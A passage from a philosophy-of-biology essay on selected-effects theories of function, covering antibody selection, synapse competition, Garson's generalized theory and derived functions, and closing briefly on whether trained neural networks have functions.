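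Strictly speaking, the cells multiply rather than the antibodies, but genes connect one antibody with the next as they connect a mother's heart with her child's. This connection also meets the condition from Kingsbury that was hard to check for the rat. If the mother cell's antibody gene had had a different letter somewhere, the daughter's would almost certainly have had that letter too.

Before the antigen arrives, a B cell has its particular receptor by chance. No earlier receptor of that shape helped to produce it, so it does not yet have the function of binding the antigen. The receptors on the cell's descendants have this function once binding the antigen has helped to produce those descendants, which can happen in the first week of an infection.

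The distinction between function and accident applies here too. One mutation in the IgY experiment cut the amount of antibody on the cell surface to about a twentieth but nearly doubled the strength of binding. In four germinal centres it became so common that the typical cell had it. It spread because it improved binding, so improving binding is its function, and the loss of surface antibody is a harmful side effect. Several other mutations made little difference to binding but became common early on because they occur easily. Under the theory they have no function, however many cells have them.

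Antibodies can also malfunction, as a malformed heart does. A B cell may come from a line of good binders but have a new mutation that ruins its receptor's fit. The receptor is still supposed to bind the antigen, but it can't. When DeWitt and colleagues reconstructed the family trees of their cells, they found that cells that had just lost a lot of affinity were mostly at the tips of the branches, with no detectable descendants.

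On Neander's narrower version of the traditional theory, the receptor does not have this function, because only the fitness of the organism's ancestors counts, and a mouse does not pass on the mutations in its B cells to its offspring. The receptor could have only a more general function, such as binding foreign substances. But her restriction concerns which lineages count rather than how long they have lasted, so it does not support the idea that a few weeks are too short. On Millikan's version, a few weeks are clearly enough if the right kind of copying and selection happens in that time.

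### A definition that covers evolution and immunity

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to define selection broadly enough to include biological evolution, the immune system and operant conditioning without making the definition empty. Their definition requires replication, variation and interaction with an environment. Replication and interaction must alternate in repeated cycles, and the interaction must cause some variants to replicate more than others. The definition does not specify how long a cycle takes or how large a population has to be.

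Antibodies satisfy this definition easily. B cells replicate their antibody genes, mutation makes the copies vary, and interaction with antigen and T cells determines which antibodies the body makes more of. Hull and colleagues recognise that the organism plays a different role here. In evolution, whole organisms interact with their environment, whereas in immunity the organism contains the antibodies and antigens that interact, and its offspring do not inherit the result. They do not think this prevents the process from being selection. They also say that selection is extremely wasteful wherever it occurs, which is consistent with the roughly ten harmful changes for every helpful one in the IgY antibody.

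In one of the commentaries the journal published with the article, François Tonneau and Michel Sokolowski objected that the supposed replicators in operant conditioning do not replicate, and that reinforcement looks more like directed mutation than natural selection. The objection about replication is close to Kingsbury's and has some force against operant conditioning, but none against the immune system, where cells copy genes and the antigen does not determine which mutations arise.

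### What evolution contributed

One may reply that evolution built the immune system, so its products owe any functions they have to evolution. The premise is true. Evolution produced the gene segments, the enzyme that starts the mutations and the competition over T cells. It has even influenced where mutations fall, since they are generally more frequent in the parts of the antibody gene that code for the binding site. The immune system as a whole has the function of producing antibodies against foreign substances, and Millikan could derive a function for each antibody from that.

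However, this history does not explain why a mouse has one antibody on day 20 rather than another. The mice in the IgY experiment all had the same kind of immune system, and their germinal centres began with the same antibody. An explanation of why tight binders became common and weak ones did not must include what the cells' recent ancestors bound in that mouse during those weeks. The selected-effects theory ties functions to explanations of this kind. If the events that explain a trait happened within days, it is hard to see why its function must be older.

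The reply's reasoning would also apply to the heart. Natural selection depends on things that evolved earlier, such as the enzymes that copy DNA, but nobody concludes that the heart owes its function to the evolution of those enzymes rather than to the pumping of earlier hearts. A selection process can confer functions of its own even when an earlier process explains why it exists.

An antibody can have both a general function that comes from the evolution of the immune system and a more specific one that comes from selection among B cells. Performing the specific function is usually a way of performing the general one, but the two can conflict, as when an antibody attacks healthy tissue.

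## Synapses and groups of neurons that compete in the brain

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes signals to another neuron or to a muscle. Young animals form many connections that they later lose. Those that remain have mostly just outlasted the others, and no cell copies them the way a dividing B cell copies its antibody genes. It is also not obvious that the connections compete, because each could last or wither independently of the others. Two sets of experiments tested for competition by interfering with one of two possible rivals and observing the other.

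### Two axons on one muscle fibre

In a newborn rodent, several motor neurons contact each muscle fibre, each through a branch of its axon, the long extension that carries its signals. Within about two weeks, all but one of the branches on each fibre withdraw. Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, studied a neck muscle in mice. About half of its fibres still have more than one axon a week after birth, nearly always two, but fewer than one in a thousand do by two weeks.

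Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists three explanations for why one axon branch stays at a junction while others disappear. Branches might disappear at random, some property of the neuron and the muscle might determine in advance which branch stays, or the axons might compete, so that one axon's success makes the other withdraw. Biologists had already seen one axon's territory grow while another's shrank, but this could also happen without competition if the losing axon was going to leave anyway and its neighbour filled the space.

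If competition is the cause, an axon that is about to lose should survive when its rival disappears. To test this, Turney and Lichtman anaesthetised mice seven or eight days old whose motor neurons contained fluorescent proteins. They focused a pulsed laser on one of the two axons at a junction. The laser destroyed that axon within hours and left the other unharmed. They usually looked at the same junction again a day later. Many attempts failed for practical reasons, such as tissue growing over the muscle, but at 14 junctions they removed the stronger axon and could see what happened to the weaker one.

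The weaker axons occupied 12 percent of their junctions on average, and two of them occupied only about 1 percent. Normally, the axon with the larger share is more than twice as likely to stay. But all 14 weaker axons stayed, and Turney and Lichtman calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was below 0.0000003. When they looked again, 12 had each taken over the whole junction, and the other two had grown to cover half and three quarters of theirs.

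At 18 other junctions, the losing axon had already detached and was retracting nearby. When Turney and Lichtman destroyed the remaining axon at each junction, ten of the 18 retracting axons grew back. The samples are small, but if the losses were random or predetermined, the retracting axons should have kept withdrawing after their rivals were gone.

The losing axon seems to withdraw on its own rather than being pushed off by the winner. In one case, found after hundreds of attempts, an axon withdrew and its sites were still empty a day after the first observation. The other axon had filled them by the next day. Turney and Lichtman think that an empty site stimulates nearby axons to grow, and they built a simple simulation on this idea. Six axons start with the sites of a junction divided randomly among them. At each step, one randomly chosen site becomes vacant, and the axon at a randomly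 chosen neighbouring site takes it over. After about a thousand steps, a single axon holds every site.

This simulation makes it harder to derive functions from the muscle experiments. Its axons are all equally fit, and in the run that Turney and Lichtman present, the axon that started with the least territory wins. Biologists call this drift, meaning that one variant replaces the others by luck. On a selected-effects theory, drift confers no functions, so a surviving connection has a function only if one of its effects helped it win.

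There is some evidence of such an effect. *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination* describes an experiment on single muscle cells grown in a dish with two motor neurons attached, one of which fired in response to blue light. When the light activated that neuron, the other one's axon gradually retracted. Turney and Lichtman also cite earlier work in which differences in activity between axons at the same junction led to the loss of synapses. If the more active axons tend to win because they are better at making the muscle respond, making it respond is the function of the surviving connection. Luck may still settle many individual contests, as it does among B cells.

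### Closing one eye, or both

The second set of experiments began in the early 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in newborn kittens. Some light still came through the lid, but the kitten could not see shapes with that eye. After about three months, they recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from both eyes. In a normal cat, about 80 percent of these cells respond to either eye. In the deprived kittens, most responded only to the eye that had stayed open. *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1970) reports that the share of cells the closed eye could influence fell from 85 percent to about 7 percent. In the fourth and fifth weeks of life, closing the eye for just three or four days sharply reduced this share. Closing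 an eye had no such effect in adult cats.

A closed eye kept far more of its influence when the other eye was closed too. *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* (Wiesel and Hubel, 1965) summarizes results from 139 cells in kittens with both eyes closed for three months. Of these cells, 41 percent responded normally, 32 percent responded abnormally and 27 percent did not respond at all. If connections withered just because they carried no useful signals, closing both eyes should have left most cells unresponsive to either one. The greater loss when only one eye was closed was therefore due to the activity of the other eye.

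Disuse still did some harm. After the closure of both eyes, 27 percent of cells were unresponsive, compared with about 10 percent after the closure of one, and the kittens deprived in both eyes behaved as if they were nearly blind. But disuse cannot explain why closing one eye almost eliminated that eye's influence on the cortex.

Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, describes an experiment by Ray Guillery that is the closest counterpart to removing an axon by laser. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through a relay station, where the cells serving a closed eye normally shrink. Guillery closed one eye of a kitten and destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open eye, so that the closed eye had no competition in the corresponding part of the visual field. The cells that served the closed eye in that part stayed normal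 in size, while the cells around them, which had been equally deprived, shrank as usual.

Wiesel also reports an experiment that combined both kinds of deprivation in one monkey. Cells in the visual cortex respond best to lines of a particular orientation. The researchers closed one of the monkey's eyes and kept the animal in the dark, except for 57 hours when the open eye saw vertical stripes. For cells tuned to vertical lines, this was like closing one eye, and most of them came to respond only to the open eye. For cells tuned to horizontal lines, it was like closing both eyes, and many of them still responded to the closed eye.

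The competition depends on the timing of activity as well as the amount. When Hubel and Wiesel gave young monkeys a squint by cutting an eye muscle, both eyes could still see, but their activity was no longer synchronized. Three of four monkeys had normal sharpness of vision in each eye, yet almost none of their cortical cells responded to both. Wiesel suggests that an input survives if it is active while the receiving cell is firing. Inputs can therefore support each other as well as compete. In a normal animal, the stronger eye makes the cell fire when the weaker eye is also active, which helps preserve the weaker eye's connection.

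What the synapses compete for is less certain. In his 2012 article on brain function, Garson mentions a growth factor that the receiving cell supplies and that synapses need to survive. Normally, bands of cortical cells dominated by one eye alternate with bands dominated by the other. Garson cites findings that adding the growth factor prevents these bands from forming, and that depriving the cortex of it makes the inputs from both eyes decay. One would expect this if the inputs share a limited supply.

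Visual experience can change how much of the cortex each eye controls, but the experiments do not show that it creates the whole arrangement. Wiesel found that the bands also formed in a monkey raised in the dark. If a kitten's cortical cells respond only to its left eye, the explanation has to include what that eye's connections did in the previous days or weeks. The kitten's evolutionary history does not explain it, since with the same genes, most of the cells would have responded to the right eye if the experimenters had closed the left one.

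### From synapses to groups of neurons

In 1973, the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and his colleagues proposed a general theory called the selective stabilization of synapses. In *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, Changeux summarizes it as the view that the environment affects the organization of a developing network by stabilizing some of its connections. The brain first grows a surplus of connections, in a pattern that is largely random and does not depend on their use. Activity then stabilizes some of them, and the rest disappear.

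According to Garson, this work grew out of a model of learning that the English physiologist J. Z. Young based on octopuses and their relatives. In Young's model, synapses at first trigger various behaviours at random. When a behaviour succeeds, it produces a signal that strengthens the synapse that triggered it and weakens or eliminates the synapses that trigger contrary behaviours. If something similar happens in a rat that learns to press a lever, selection among behaviours and selection among synapses are the same process described at two levels.

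In Changeux's view, activity can act only on connections that already exist: "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus." He writes, in a passage that Cziko quotes in *Universal Selection Theory and the Second Darwinian Revolution*, that the system seems to become more orderly as it receives "instructions" from the environment, but he thinks this impression is mistaken. Immunologists similarly rejected instruction when they gave up the idea that an antigen moulds its antibody.

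Selection may also act on whole neurons. Many more neurons form in a vertebrate embryo than survive, and the number of survivors depends on how much tissue there is for them to connect with. Grafting an extra limb onto an embryo increases the number of motor neurons that survive, and removing a limb reduces it. Competition for growth factors from the target tissue would explain this, because a neuron that takes up more of them leaves less for the others. But Garson notes that nobody knows exactly which feature gives a neuron the advantage. A selected-effects theorist could therefore be confident that this process gives the surviving neurons a function without being able to say what that function is.

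In 1978, Gerald Edelman, who had worked in immunology and supported the selectionist theory of antibodies, proposed that the main units of selection in the brain are groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) describes two stages of selection. During development, processes such as cell movement, cell death and the growth of axons produce a large variety of groups, called the primary repertoire. Experience then strengthens some populations of synapses within and between groups and weakens others. This produces a secondary repertoire of groups that are more likely to respond when similar signals arrive again. A third process, called reentry, coordinates groups in different parts of the brain through continuous signals in both directions.

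Edelman argued against the idea that the brain is a computer following instructions. Brains differ in their fine structure, and he thought the differences were too large for any machine built on ordinary engineering principles to tolerate. If the brain works by selection, then selection acts on this variation.

The evidence that neurons act in groups is stronger than the evidence that experience selects among groups. Edelman cites a 1989 experiment by Charles Gray and Wolf Singer, in which neighbouring neurons in a cat's visual cortex fired in a shared rhythm of about 40 cycles per second while a moving bar was in view. Two objects shown together produced two separate patterns. The experiment suggests that neurons cooperate in groups, but not that those groups prevailed over others because of what they did. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among groups of neurons, and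 observes that Edelman's evidence concerns synapses. He sees this as no reason to doubt selection among synapses, which has many good examples.

### Growth as an alternative to pruning

Dale Purves and colleagues (1996) and Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski (1997) argued that Changeux and Edelman had greatly exaggerated the role of elimination. On their view, called neural construction, activity causes new connections to grow where the brain needs them. Some connections grow in the wrong places and are pruned, but most form where the brain is likely to use them. Purves and colleagues pointed out that the numbers of synapses and neuronal branches in the human brain increase between birth and puberty. If development consisted of early overproduction followed by a long period of elimination, these numbers should fall.

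Changeux and Olaf Sporns replied that selection runs in repeated cycles. After one round of elimination, the surviving neurons put out new branches and another round follows, in different regions and at different ages. The total can rise throughout if each wave of growth adds more than the next round of pruning removes. The passage that Cziko quotes, from a 1985 book, already states that synapses multiply "in successive waves from birth to puberty", so Changeux did not invent this answer to save the theory. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, which presents a more recent model of evolution among brain states, is therefore a little unfair to describe the original theories as a single round of variation and selection.

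The reply shows that a rising total of synapses is compatible with selection, but not that selection produces most of the brain's wiring. No count of synapses could show that, because one would also need to know how new branches find their places and whether branches disappear because others succeed.

Studies of single axons have found both selection and new growth. Antonella Antonini and Michael Stryker closed one eye in young kittens and looked at the axons that carry signals from the relay station to the cortex. Within six or seven days, the axons for the closed eye were shorter and had fewer branches than those for the open eye, which fits selection. But the open eye's axons were also longer and more branched than in a normal kitten, so they had also grown. The muscle experiments showed something similar, as the weaker axon survived because the competing axon was gone and then grew over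 the vacant sites.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because selection does not need random variation. Garson allows that activity could guide the growth of new synapses and competition could then eliminate some of them. When growth is guided, fewer of the new synapses are useless, so selection eliminates fewer of them. He thinks that nobody knows how common selection is in the brain compared with construction, and that no theoretical argument has settled the question.

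### Hebb's rule and strengthening without rivals

The difference matters for functions because Garson holds that neural selection creates new ones and construction does not. His model of construction is a principle that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. When one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, some change takes place that makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebb suggested that the first neuron's axon endings might grow to cover more of the second. A common mathematical version is

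Δw = ηxy

where w is the strength of the connection, Δw is the change in it, x and y are the activity of the sending and the receiving neuron, and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.

No other connection appears in this formula. Suppose that two synapses on the same neuron each have a strength of 0.5, and that the rule adds 0.1 to one of them. That synapse rises to 0.6 and the other stays at 0.5. Modellers often add a further rule that keeps the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant. If the total has to remain 1, the strengths become about 0.55 and 0.45, so strengthening one synapse now weakens the other. Garson points out that including this rule in a model does not show which biological mechanism, if any, is responsible for it.

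Biologists do not always distinguish Hebbian strengthening from competition. For example, *Muscarinic Receptors in Developmental Axonal Competition at the Neuromuscular Junction* uses the phrase "Hebbian competition" for the contest between axons on a muscle fibre. In Garson's terms, "Hebbian" describes only the strengthening through joint activity, and the competition is additional.

Francis Crick had challenged this distinction in a 1989 critique of Edelman, writing that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection", since any account of how the brain matures has to explain why some synapses grow stronger and others weaken or vanish. Edelman answered that Crick and other critics had misunderstood what selection is, but the objection is serious for a theory of function, because if all strengthening counts as selection, almost anything the brain does repeatedly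 becomes one of its functions, including an epileptic seizure. Larry Wright's definition had the same defect, as the example of the man gripping an electrified pole showed.

Garson replies with an example of four neurons, in which A connects to C and B connects to D. A and C often fire together, so their connection strengthens, while B and D do not, so theirs weakens. One connection does better than the other, but neither affects the other's chances of lasting, just as if they were in different people's brains. Garson does not count this as selection, because he thinks selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Synapses usually do this by competing, though he does not think competition is the only way.

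He also considers whether a neuron that forms many new synapses might outdo one that forms few, which would make construction a kind of selection. He answers that a neuron's tendency to form new synapses does not help its existing ones last, just as a person's talent for making friends does not prolong any particular friendship. If having many synapses makes the neuron itself more likely to survive, selection is acting on neurons rather than on synapses.

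On Garson's view, strengthening a connection without affecting any other can at most amplify a function that the connection already has. Two synapses might have grown equally strong because each reliably made its target fire. If strengthening the first weakened a neighbouring synapse and strengthening the second changed nothing else, only the first acquires a new function, although past success explains the strength of both. Someone who cares mainly about the explanatory role of functions may find this arbitrary. The reason to accept it is that a theory without some such restriction would attribute functions to the seizure and the electrified grip.

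Garson's reason for excluding seizures is not that they are harmful. He accepts that drug-taking can have a function in an addict, because it displaces other behaviours by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Its function is then to release dopamine, even if this conflicts with what evolution selected the reward system to do.

Addiction also shows that the answer can differ between synapses and behaviours. Garson argues that drug-taking would have this function even if every change in the addict's synapses followed Hebb's rule without competition, because the behaviours would still have competed. Similarly, a rat's lever-pressing in Skinner's box could still have a function even if the rat's synapses strengthened independently of one another.

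### Whether anything in the brain is copied

Some theorists deny that even clear cases of competition amount to evolution. Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and Phil Husbands argued in 2012 that Changeux's and Edelman's theories are selectionist but not truly Darwinian, because nothing in them makes copies of itself that inherit its variations. They applied the biologist John Maynard Smith's standard, which requires multiplication, inheritance and variability. A group of neurons may vary and be strengthened by experience, but it does not meet this standard because it does not multiply.

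Selection among groups of neurons can achieve less because the groups are not copied. Among B cells, each round of selection starts from several modified copies of a cell that succeeded earlier, but a strengthened group of neurons remains a single group in one place. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* therefore describes Edelman's and Changeux's models as hill-climbing, a search that combines exploring new possibilities with exploiting those that have worked. Such models can still account for a wide range of behaviour, including learning from reward.

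Szathmáry and others have since looked for something in the brain that could be copied. They propose that patterns of activity replicate even though neurons and synapses do not, and they call this Darwinian neurodynamics. Hamidi and Deacon describe a 2021 model by Dániel Czégel and colleagues in which many small networks each produce a sequence of activity. A fixed scheme translates each sequence into a candidate solution to a problem. The sequences that give better solutions spread to neighbouring networks, which learn to reproduce them, and copying errors supply new variants. Copying activity could be much faster than adding or removing synapses, which takes hours or days.

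If neurons copied patterns in this way, the brain would have true lineages, with many generations while solving one problem. But the evidence is slight. Supporters point out that people often make no progress on a problem for a long time and then suddenly solve it, much as evolving populations can change little for long periods and then change quickly. Many other theories of problem-solving could predict the same. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which defends the approach, concedes that experiments have not yet shown that neurons copy patterns in this way.

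The dispute is mainly about how well selection in the brain can produce new solutions. A process without copying may be bad at building complex solutions step by step, but it could still explain why one synapse is there and another is not. But a synapse that merely outlasts its rivals, like a rat's lasting disposition to press a lever, has a direct proper function on Garson's theory but not on the traditional one.

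The muscle fibre may be an intermediate case. When an axon takes over a vacant site, it grows a new contact from a neighbouring one, and Turney and Lichtman simulate each contact as an individual organism in a population. If the neighbouring contact had belonged to the other axon, the new one would have too, which is roughly the kind of dependence that Kingsbury requires of a copy. But all of an axon's contacts get their properties from the same neuron, as red blood cells get theirs from the same marrow. A traditional theorist might grant that these contacts have ancestors, but could hardly say the same of a connection in a kitten's cortex that stayed in place while its neighbour withdrew.

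## Garson's generalized theory, which counts retention as well as copying

Under Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory (GSE), such a connection has a function of its own even though it has no ancestors. In a 2017 article, Garson defines a trait's function as whatever activity contributed to the differential reproduction or differential retention of the trait's bearer within a population.

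Like the traditional theory, this definition is about the past, since the activity has to be one of the causes of the trait's success.

Differential reproduction means that one variant leaves more copies than another. It covers everything that has a function on the traditional theory, and GSE gives each of those things the same function. GSE adds differential retention, which means that one variant lasts longer than another, whether or not either leaves copies. In a 2024 article, Garson gives the example of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, where some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. Another example is an infant that learns to cry piercingly because this attracts its father's attention better than a softer cry. Garson thinks that some parts of ecosystems and some social institutions may qualify too.

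A synapse does not gain a function just by lasting a long time. If it survives for decades only because nothing disturbs it, it has not outlasted a rival because of anything it did. The phrase "within a population" also requires that the items affect one another's prospects, as competing synapses do. Garson relies on this condition to deny that rocks on a beach have functions.

The 2024 version refers to the success of the trait itself, not that of its bearer. This makes little difference for stripes, which spread when striped zebras breed, but it matters more for a synapse, which can outlast its neighbour without making the animal live longer.

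### The parity argument

GSE covers evolution, learning and the brain with a single definition, but Garson does not rest his case on this, since a false theory could have the same advantage. His main argument is that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory are equally good reasons for accepting GSE. It has five steps:

1. The reason to accept the traditional theory is that it meets three requirements, by accounting for the distinction between function and accident, the explanatory role of functions and the possibility of failure.
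2. Differential retention without copying meets the same three requirements.
3. The condition that only copied things have functions is therefore not needed to meet them, and is arbitrary.
4. If two theories meet the requirements equally well, we should prefer the one without an arbitrary condition.
5. So anyone who accepts the traditional theory for this reason should accept GSE instead.

Garson adds that a theory of function should also roughly agree with biologists about which things have functions.

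An example from Garson and Papineau lets us check the second step. A rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food when the connection from the red-sensitive neuron triggers feeding, but nothing when the other connection does. As a result, the first connection stays and the second disappears.

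On GSE, the surviving connection has the function of making the rat feed, because that effect explains why the connection is still there. The connection also uses energy whenever it is active, but that did not help it survive, so using energy is an accident. If a toxin later blocks the connection, it will still be supposed to make the rat feed but will be unable to.

So the second step seems correct, with one qualification. A malformed heart can have a function that it has never performed, because its ancestors performed it. A retained synapse has no such ancestors, so retention can give it only a function that it has performed itself. This does not count against GSE, which still recognises functions that come from copying, but it means that retention and copying are not quite equivalent as sources of function.

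### Doubts about selected effects themselves

The parity argument gives someone who rejects the traditional theory no reason to accept GSE. Kingsbury's 2023 article replies to several such critics, including Matthewson, who asked how much selection a function requires, and Christie and colleagues, who argue that selected-effects theorists leave out most of what evolutionary biologists say about how a trait came to be common or rare.

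One of their examples is the Gouldian finch, which comes in two types. Aggressive birds fight for nesting holes, while the others put more effort into raising their young. The aggressive birds stay at about a quarter of the population because they have to fight each other more often as their numbers grow. A selected-effects theorist would say that the function of the hormones behind the aggression is to win nesting holes. But this does not explain why a quarter of the birds have high levels of these hormones, or why the two types coexist.

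Kingsbury answers that the theory is meant to explain why a particular finch has the trait, and that its ancestors' success in competition is part of that explanation. Garson cannot easily give the same answer, because he doubts that natural selection explains why any particular animal has a trait. He can say instead that a function only helps to explain why the trait's frequency is above zero. The difficulty is smaller for a retained synapse, because the synapse that competed is the one whose presence needs explaining.

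García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, make a more basic objection. Some of their criticisms apply only to versions of the theory that give a function to everything an organism inherits. Those versions would give a function to the red colour of heart muscle, which animals inherit as reliably as the ability to pump. GSE avoids this problem because being red did not help hearts spread.

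Their central criticism, however, also applies to GSE. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter, which lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. It can act only on organisms that are already working to stay alive and reproduce. The traits it lets through must already have been functioning, so tracing their functions to earlier selection raises the same question about still earlier traits, and so on without end. They suggest defining function in terms of the work that counters an organism's constant tendency toward disorder. On this view, a trait is functional because it benefits the organism, and selection merely preserves traits that are already beneficial.

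A selected-effects theorist can agree that selection is a filter, because a filter can explain a result without doing work, as a sieve explains why sifted flour has no lumps. The regress also doesn't seem to follow, because doing something useful is different from having the function of doing it. The first zebra's stripes could have deterred flies before they had that function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon also face Millikan's question about theories based on present abilities, since a stopped heart does no work. But if they are right, selection does not confer functions however long it lasts, so the length of a training run is irrelevant.

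In a 2020 review of Garson's book, Brandon Conley says he thinks Garson too quickly dismisses another alternative, organizational theories, which hold that an item's function is roughly whatever it does to maintain itself. Garson objects that panic attacks would then have functions, because they can cause thoughts and behaviour that make further attacks more likely. Conley replies that GSE has equally odd implications, since Garson argues that many mental disorders may be functional. For example, a person may retain patterns of thought and behaviour because they help in a dangerous environment, and these patterns may amount to a conduct disorder once the person has left it. Conley regards GSE as a serious theory but thinks Garson overstates the case for it.

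### Representing things that evolution never met

GSE is especially useful to defenders of teleosemantics, who have to explain how people can think about things their ancestors never met, such as Papineau's traffic lights. Philosophers call this the problem of novel contents. Reading is another example, because writing is only about five thousand years old and evolution cannot have selected anyone's ancestors for recognising a printed word such as "microwave".

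Garson and Papineau solve it with the example of the rat that learns to eat red things. Selection among the rat's synapses gives the surviving connection the function of making the rat feed. Feeding succeeds only if there is something edible in front of the rat, so in the usual version of teleosemantics, the connection's activity represents something edible. In Neander's version, it represents something red, because the connection has the function of responding to red things. In both versions, the rat acquires the representation when the connection acquires its function.

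The example is very simplified, but there is evidence that the brain has a suitable mechanism. An unexpected reward makes certain neurons in the midbrain release a burst of dopamine into areas that help control behaviour. It is less clear how this reinforces a behaviour. Garson and Papineau favour the hypothesis that the burst strengthens the synapses that took part in the rewarded behaviour at the expense of their competitors.

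The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that a single synapse can represent food. She reasons that a receiving cell has access only to something like the amount of chemical messenger in the gap between the cells, so the signal should be about nothing more distant than that. Garson and Papineau answer that a signal represents whatever has to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed, rather than what is nearest to the cell, and for the rat that is the presence of food. They add that the account would also work for a group of synapses that strengthens at another group's expense, although the evidence for competition between groups is weaker.

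A child could learn to recognise written words in a similar way. Suppose several connections respond to the printed word "dog". Some lead the child to say "dog" and others lead her to say "bog", and encouragement makes the correct ones last longer. The surviving connections would have the function of producing the right response to the word, and their activity would represent the word. Psychologists would have to find out how much of learning to read works this way.

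Garson and Papineau also use an idea of Millikan's to suggest how selection might produce concepts. Someone who cannot tell candyfloss from fibreglass insulation might have a single concept for both. He might eat some candyfloss and conclude that the stuff is sweet, then try some fibreglass and conclude that it is not. The contradiction would lead him to drop the concept or divide it in two. Concepts that keep producing consistent judgements survive, so consistency plays the part that food plays for the rat.

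### Functions inherited from an evolved mechanism

The traditional theory can also account for new functions through Millikan's derived proper functions, which an item inherits from whatever produced it. Roloff explains this alternative with her example of the chameleon, assuming for simplicity that chameleons change colour for camouflage and not just to signal to each other.

The mechanism that arranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin has a direct function, because earlier mechanisms of the same kind helped chameleons survive. It is supposed to produce a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on, which Millikan calls a relational function. If the chameleon sits on a leaf of an unusual green, the mechanism is supposed to produce that green, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour before. The resulting pattern has no direct function, because it is not a copy of an earlier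 one, but it inherits the mechanism's function of hiding the animal from predators.

In general, an item has a derived function F if its producer has the function F, performs F by first making items like this one, and made this one in roughly the way that accounts for the producer's past successes. An item does not inherit functions that its producer performs independently of making it.

The same reasoning applies to honeybees. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance whose form depends on where the nectar is. The mechanism behind the dance is supposed to match the dance to the nectar's location so that other bees fly there and bring nectar back. A dance that indicates nectar to the southeast therefore has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier dance was exactly like it.

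In the rat's case, the evolved mechanism is operant conditioning, whose function is to produce connections that make an animal repeat whatever behaviour has brought a reward. This rat was rewarded for feeding on red things, so the connection from its red-sensitive neuron inherits the function of making it feed on them. Garson and Papineau accept that all the familiar mechanisms of within-lifetime selection evolved to produce useful traits, so GSE and the traditional theory give those traits the same functions. Conley thinks this weakens the case for GSE, because the traditional theory can already deal with many of the examples that motivate GSE.

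Garson concedes in his 2019 book that derived functions would account for the functions of things without ancestors, but he finds them cumbersome because the traditional theorist first denies direct functions to all such things and then needs another kind of function for some of them. Roloff replies that derived functions are not an extra part of the theory. Some mechanisms clearly have relational functions, and a derived function is just a relational function described together with the circumstances. GSE would need the same distinction, because retained things can have relational functions too.

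Roloff seems to be right about this, which leaves GSE with little advantage in simplicity. But the availability of derived functions does not justify the copying condition, and Roloff does not say that it does. The rat's connection could have the same function both because conditioning produced it and because it outlasted its rival. In his reply to Conley, Garson adds that the copying condition does not exclude all the odd cases, since clay crystals can arguably undergo a form of natural selection and nobody thinks that a crystal can malfunction.

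Garson also argued in his book that derived functions are too limited to solve the problem of novel contents. A bee's dance can vary in only a few respects, such as direction and distance, so it could never represent communism. Roloff points out that this limitation is specific to bees. If people have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just encountered, the concepts it produces can be about democracy or anything else. The problem therefore does not favour GSE, because a traditional theorist can solve it too.

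Garson and Papineau use addictive drugs as a case in which the two theories disagree. Conditioning normally strengthens synapses that have led to biological rewards such as food. A drug like cocaine releases dopamine directly, so the synapses that led to taking it become stronger without any such reward. They call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, a by-product that evolution did not select for. They argue that because the mechanism has no evolved function to pass on to the synapses it strengthens, those synapses' function of seeking the drug must come from selection within the addict's lifetime.

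Roloff answers that a producer can pass on its functions even when something has gone wrong. Otherwise a false belief would have no function, because the mechanism that formed it did not work in quite the way that explains its past successes. In the addict, dopamine strengthens synapses as usual, and only the cause of its release is abnormal. This answer shows that the synapses have derived functions, but perhaps not the ones that Garson and Papineau had in mind. Conditioning is ultimately supposed to lead to things like food, so a synapse that leads to cocaine would inherit a purpose that it fails to achieve, whereas on GSE the same synapse does what it is supposed to do.

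The theories also differ about how much selection a new trait needs before it has a function. As Roloff notes, a derived function requires a long history of selection for the mechanism that produces the trait, but none for the trait itself. The rat's connection could therefore have its function as soon as conditioning produced it, whereas on GSE it must first outlast a rival.

### A training procedure that people designed

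People designed the training procedures, so networks cannot inherit functions from them in quite the way that synapses inherit functions from conditioning. According to Roloff, a device that has no function cannot give its products derived functions. Anyone who argues that networks inherit functions from a training procedure therefore has to explain how the procedure got a function of its own.

A training procedure such as gradient descent could plausibly get its function in two ways. Programmers have kept reusing procedures that produced good networks and abandoned others, so gradient descent may have a direct function through copying, as other tools and customs can on Millikan's view. It may instead get its function from its designers' intentions, as a can-opener built on a new principle does. Millikan can say this without arguing in a circle because she thinks human intentions get their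 own functions from evolution.

In either case, the function would be relational. Roloff gives the example of a camera, which is supposed to produce a picture of whatever is in front of it. Similarly, gradient descent could have the function of producing a network that fits whatever examples people give it. A network trained on photographs of birds would then have the derived function of identifying birds. The length of training would not matter, because the network itself would not have to go through selection.

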